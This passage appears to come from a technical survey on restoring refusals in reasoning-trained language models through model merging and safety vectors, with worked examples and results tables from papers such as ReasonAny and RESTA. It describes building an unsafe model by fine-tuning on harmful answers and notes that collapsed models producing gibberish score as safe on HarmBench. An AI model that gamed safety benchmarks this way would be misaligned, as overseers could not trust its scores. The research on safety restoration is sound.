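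A hypothetical model has two weights. It solves 20 per cent of hard problems for each unit of the first weight and refuses 30 per cent of harmful requests for each unit of the second, up to 100 per cent. The parent model's weights are (1, 3), so it solves 20 per cent of the problems and refuses 90 per cent of the requests. Reasoning training moves the weights to (4, 1), which raises accuracy to 80 per cent and lowers refusals to 30 per cent. To make a safety vector, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the parent on harmful answers, which moves the copy's weights to (2, 1). The vector is (1, 3) − (2, 1) = (−1, 2). Its first number is negative, so adding it to the reasoning model lowers accuracy somewhat.

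| Scale *λ* | Weights | Hard problems solved | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reasoning model) | (4, 1) | 80% | 30% |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 2) | 70% | 60% |
| 1 | (3, 3) | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | (2, 5) | 40% | 100% |

Raising the vector's scale from 1 to 2 lowers accuracy by 20 points and raises refusal by only 10. The second weight is then well above the level required for full refusal, and in a real model the excess would probably cause refusals of harmless requests. Averaging the reasoning model equally with its parent gives (2.5, 2). The merged model refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests, the same as the vector at a scale of 0.5, but it solves only 50 per cent of the problems, compared with 70 per cent for the vector.

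A merged model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the mix. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) averaged Qwen3 models that answer directly with versions that think first. Accuracy and reasoning length changed slowly while the thinking model's share was low, then jumped. Some merged models were more accurate than the thinking model and wrote less, including a 4-billion-weight model with a thinking share of 0.8 and a 30-billion-weight model with a share of 0.7. A parent model might therefore make up 20 or 30 per cent of a merge without lowering accuracy. Whether so small a share would restore refusals would have to be measured separately.

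Merging models and adding safety vectors both depend on the models having a common parent. Two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same job with their neurons in a different order. The weight at a given position then has a different function in each network, and the average of the two weights may serve neither function. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly keep their neurons in the same places.

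### From RLHF to safety vectors

Researchers first used model averaging to address the opposite problem, in which a model loses skills during RLHF. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin and colleagues compared several remedies and found model averaging especially effective. They then varied the averaging ratio across groups of layers, choosing the ratios that gave the highest alignment reward for a given loss of skill. This improved the trade-off on models such as OpenLLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B. Wang and colleagues note that a slight loss of general performance remained.

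Later work used safety vectors to restore refusals that models had lost during ordinary fine-tuning. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduced RESTA and tested it on versions of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned for particular domains. RESTA treats the effect of fine-tuning as a useful shift plus an unwanted shift away from safety, and adds the safety vector to cancel the unwanted part. A variant first drops some of the fine-tuning changes at random and enlarges the rest.

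Building the vector requires an unsafe model, which takes little data to make. *LSSF* (2026) makes one by fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmful requests with compliant answers. Reversing the sign of the resulting weight change gives the safety vector. The method then adds back only a low-rank part of the vector, made up of a few of its main directions. *EnchTable* (2025) scales the vector at two levels, coarse and fine, to limit interference with what the model has learned, and reports a good balance between safety and usefulness on three fine-tuned models.

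*SafeMERGE* (2025) tested the simpler idea of merging a fine-tuned model with an instruct model. A factor of 0.5 for the instruct model worked best, but the merged model still did worse at its task than models protected in other ways. *SafeMERGE* attributes this to the merge erasing what fine-tuning had taught. This problem should be more serious for a reasoning model, which has learned more that a merge could erase.

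### Merging a distilled model with a safe relative

In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged the R1-distilled Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights with safe models of the same sizes. They made each safe model by giving the Qwen2.5 instruct version further safety training with LoRA.

They compared several ways to merge the two models. Linear merging averages them. Task arithmetic starts from the base model and adds the changes that produced each model, here with a scale of 0.3. If that scale applies to both sets of changes, as their description suggests, the merged model keeps three tenths of the changes from reasoning training.

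Their own method, ReasonAny, adds the changes at full scale but only at selected weights. It runs 100 mathematics examples and 100 safety examples through the models and records the gradient at each weight, which measures how strongly a small change to that weight would affect the training loss. It takes the safety model's changes at the 5 per cent of weights with the largest gradients and the reasoning model's changes at the 5 per cent with the smallest. It leaves out any weight selected from both models and adds the remaining changes to the base model.

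The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and the ASR on HarmBench.

| Size and model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion: safe model | 74.0% | 13.3% | 8% |
| R1 student | 86.2% | 60.0% | 46% |
| Linear merge | 43.8% | 0.0% | 31% |
| Task arithmetic | 42.8% | 6.7% | 40% |
| ReasonAny | 69.4% | 33.3% | 8% |
| 14 billion: safe model | 76.6% | 20.0% | 6% |
| R1 student | 92.4% | 63.3% | 21% |
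| Linear merge | 80.8% | 13.3% | 10% |
| Task arithmetic | 81.0% | 36.7% | 9% |
| ReasonAny | 83.2% | 46.7% | 3% |
| 32 billion: safe model | 82.2% | 23.3% | 4% |
| R1 student | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26% |
| Linear merge | 81.2% | 16.7% | 6% |
| Task arithmetic | 82.8% | 30.0% | 11% |
| ReasonAny | 92.4% | 56.7% | 4% |

In the two larger sizes, the linear merge refused almost as reliably as the safe model but solved fewer AIME problems, so it lost everything that reasoning training had added on that test. ReasonAny's ASR was no higher than the safe model's at any size, and it kept much more of the reasoning ability than the linear merge did. Yang and colleagues say that ReasonAny's 7-billion merge recovered 98.9 per cent of the reasoning ability, but they measured this on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths. On the AIME, it kept 43 per cent of the student's gain over the safe model, and the larger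 merges kept 62 and 67 per cent. On MATH500, the 7-billion merge did worse than both of the models it combined.

The 7-billion-parameter merges may have done badly partly because the models were not closely enough related. DeepSeek lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student's starting point, but Yang and colleagues measured the student's changes from the general base model, so their "reasoning" changes would include Alibaba's earlier mathematics training. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the same merging methods also failed on a Llama student.

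Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is stored in the weights with small gradients. Adding only the changes at those weights to the 7-billion-parameter base model gave 83 per cent on GSM8K, while adding the changes at large-gradient weights made the model collapse. The GSM8K score could also mean that changes at small-gradient weights do little, and so leave the base model's own skill at easy problems intact. The AIME results of the larger merges are better evidence that some reasoning carried over.

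Several failed merges scored as very safe because they produced gibberish, which, as Yang and colleagues point out, the HarmBench classifier does not label as harmful. The 7-billion-weight model merged with DARE, which randomly drops most of the weight changes and enlarges the rest, had an ASR of zero but solved only 0.5 per cent of GSM8K. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable text looks to a language model, was about 506,000, compared with 9.3 for the safe model.

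Other problems make the results less certain. Yang and colleagues compared scales of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 on GSM8K and HarmBench, among other tests, and reported the chosen setting's results on the same tests. They did not test harmless requests that look harmful. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The R1-distilled Llama student scores 64.4 per cent on MATH500 in one comparison and 84.4 in another, and two of the three safety scores in the 7-billion-parameter ablation are identical to the Llama merge's. An independent rerun would be more useful than further analysis of these numbers.

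### Low-rank updates as safety vectors

The LoRA update that Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained on distilled reasoning models is also a safety vector. They trained it directly on the reasoning model, so it needs no unsafe counterpart and fits the weights the developer adds it to.

Besides lowering the rank, they looked for the smallest set of matrices worth updating. Each feed-forward layer in the Qwen models has three weight matrices. Updating only the "up projection", one of the two that widen the signal, worked about as well as updating all three, and better on the two coding tests. Updating only the matrix that narrows the signal back down gave clearly worse results.

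In a further experiment they edited a finished update before adding it. The method, OrthoMerge, removes the part of the update that overlaps with the strongest directions of the original weight matrix, then enlarges what is left:

$$\Delta W' = \lambda\,(I-U_kU_k^{\top})\,\Delta W\,(I-V_kV_k^{\top})$$

*U_k* and *V_k* hold the 64 strongest output and input directions of the original matrix. Suppose there is only one strong output direction, (1, 0), and the update would move the output by (0.3, 0.4). Removing the overlap with the strong direction leaves (0, 0.4), which reduces the length of the movement from 0.5 to 0.4. Scaling by 1.25 restores the original length.

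Without the enlargement, the edited update made the model less safe than the unedited one did, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried several scales from 1 upwards. On the 14-billion-weight student, the best setting improved the trade-off on the AIME and GPQA, and did slightly better on one coding test and slightly worse on the other. They call these results preliminary. They also excluded jailbreaks from all their tests because, they say, jailbreaks need other defences, so their updates may protect only against plain requests.

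*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) proposes LoRA updates as plug-in safety patches for instruct models and adds them in rounds as new jailbreak methods appear. It excludes reasoning models aligned through reinforcement learning because their training differs too much.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning

No published experiment seems to have added a safety vector to a model with a documented run of reasoning RL and reported its refusals before and after. The nearest case is Yang and colleagues' merge of a safe model with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early release of Alibaba's QwQ whose training is not well documented. Merging with ReasonAny lowered QwQ's score for harmful content from 1.72 to 1.20, equal to the safe model's. The merged model solved 36.7 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 53.3 for QwQ and 23.3 for the safe model. A linear merge was almost as safe,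 at 1.28, but its MATH500 score fell from 84.4 to 15.2 per cent. The HarmBench column for these models repeats the scores from another safety test, so it contains no attack success rates.

One public merge contains a model that went through large-scale reasoning RL. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, which combines R1 with V3-0324, a later version of V3. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The merge takes all the routed experts from R1 and everything else, including the attention layers, from V3-0324. The benchmarks reported for the release are MT-Bench (conversation), the AIME (math) and BigCodeBench (programming), none of which tests refusals.

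Running DeepSeek's 1,120 safety questions on the merge, without a filter, could help show which of its parts affect how often it gives unsafe replies. If it gave them as often as R1, the cause would probably lie in the experts. If it behaved like V3-0324, the cause would probably lie in the parts taken from that model. The test could not show that reinforcement learning removed refusals, because R1 and V3 were trained separately from the same base model.

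A cleaner test would use the 32-billion-parameter instruct model that Cho and colleagues trained with reasoning RL. Its parent model is documented, so anyone with both sets of weights could average them in several proportions and measure refusal, over-refusal and mathematics performance for each mix. A longer RL run than theirs would give a clearer answer.

### Choosing the scale and the safe model

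Merging avoids a training run on the reasoning model, but it still needs safety data. The developer must find a scale that restores refusals without making the model collapse, and each new pair of models may need a different one. Testing only on harmful prompts would favour large scales, so the developer also needs to test on harmless look-alikes and hard reasoning problems. The penalty that Zhu and colleagues used during reasoning SFT needs similar tuning, though it acts before refusals are lost.

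Simply averaging a model with its parent is unlikely to make it much safer than the parent. *SafeMERGE* cites Mistral-7B-Instruct as an example of an instruct model that is not very safe, and found Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct noticeably less safe than the older Llama-2-7B-Chat. Merging safe models can also produce an unsafe one. *AlignMerge* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues in which common merging recipes produced badly misaligned models from components that were each safe. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a merged model's safety may vary with capability level, so an average safety score on easy prompts could miss a failure on difficult ones.

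The result of merging also depends on which related model is used. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed base-model weights into instruct versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, at shares from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the base model's level. Merging a reasoning model with its base model to restore refusal would therefore probably make it less safe.

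Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed in the same experiment, and Qwen's stayed between 60 and 62 per cent at every share. Merging changed the model's behaviour without removing its hazardous knowledge, and in this respect it is probably no better than refusal training.
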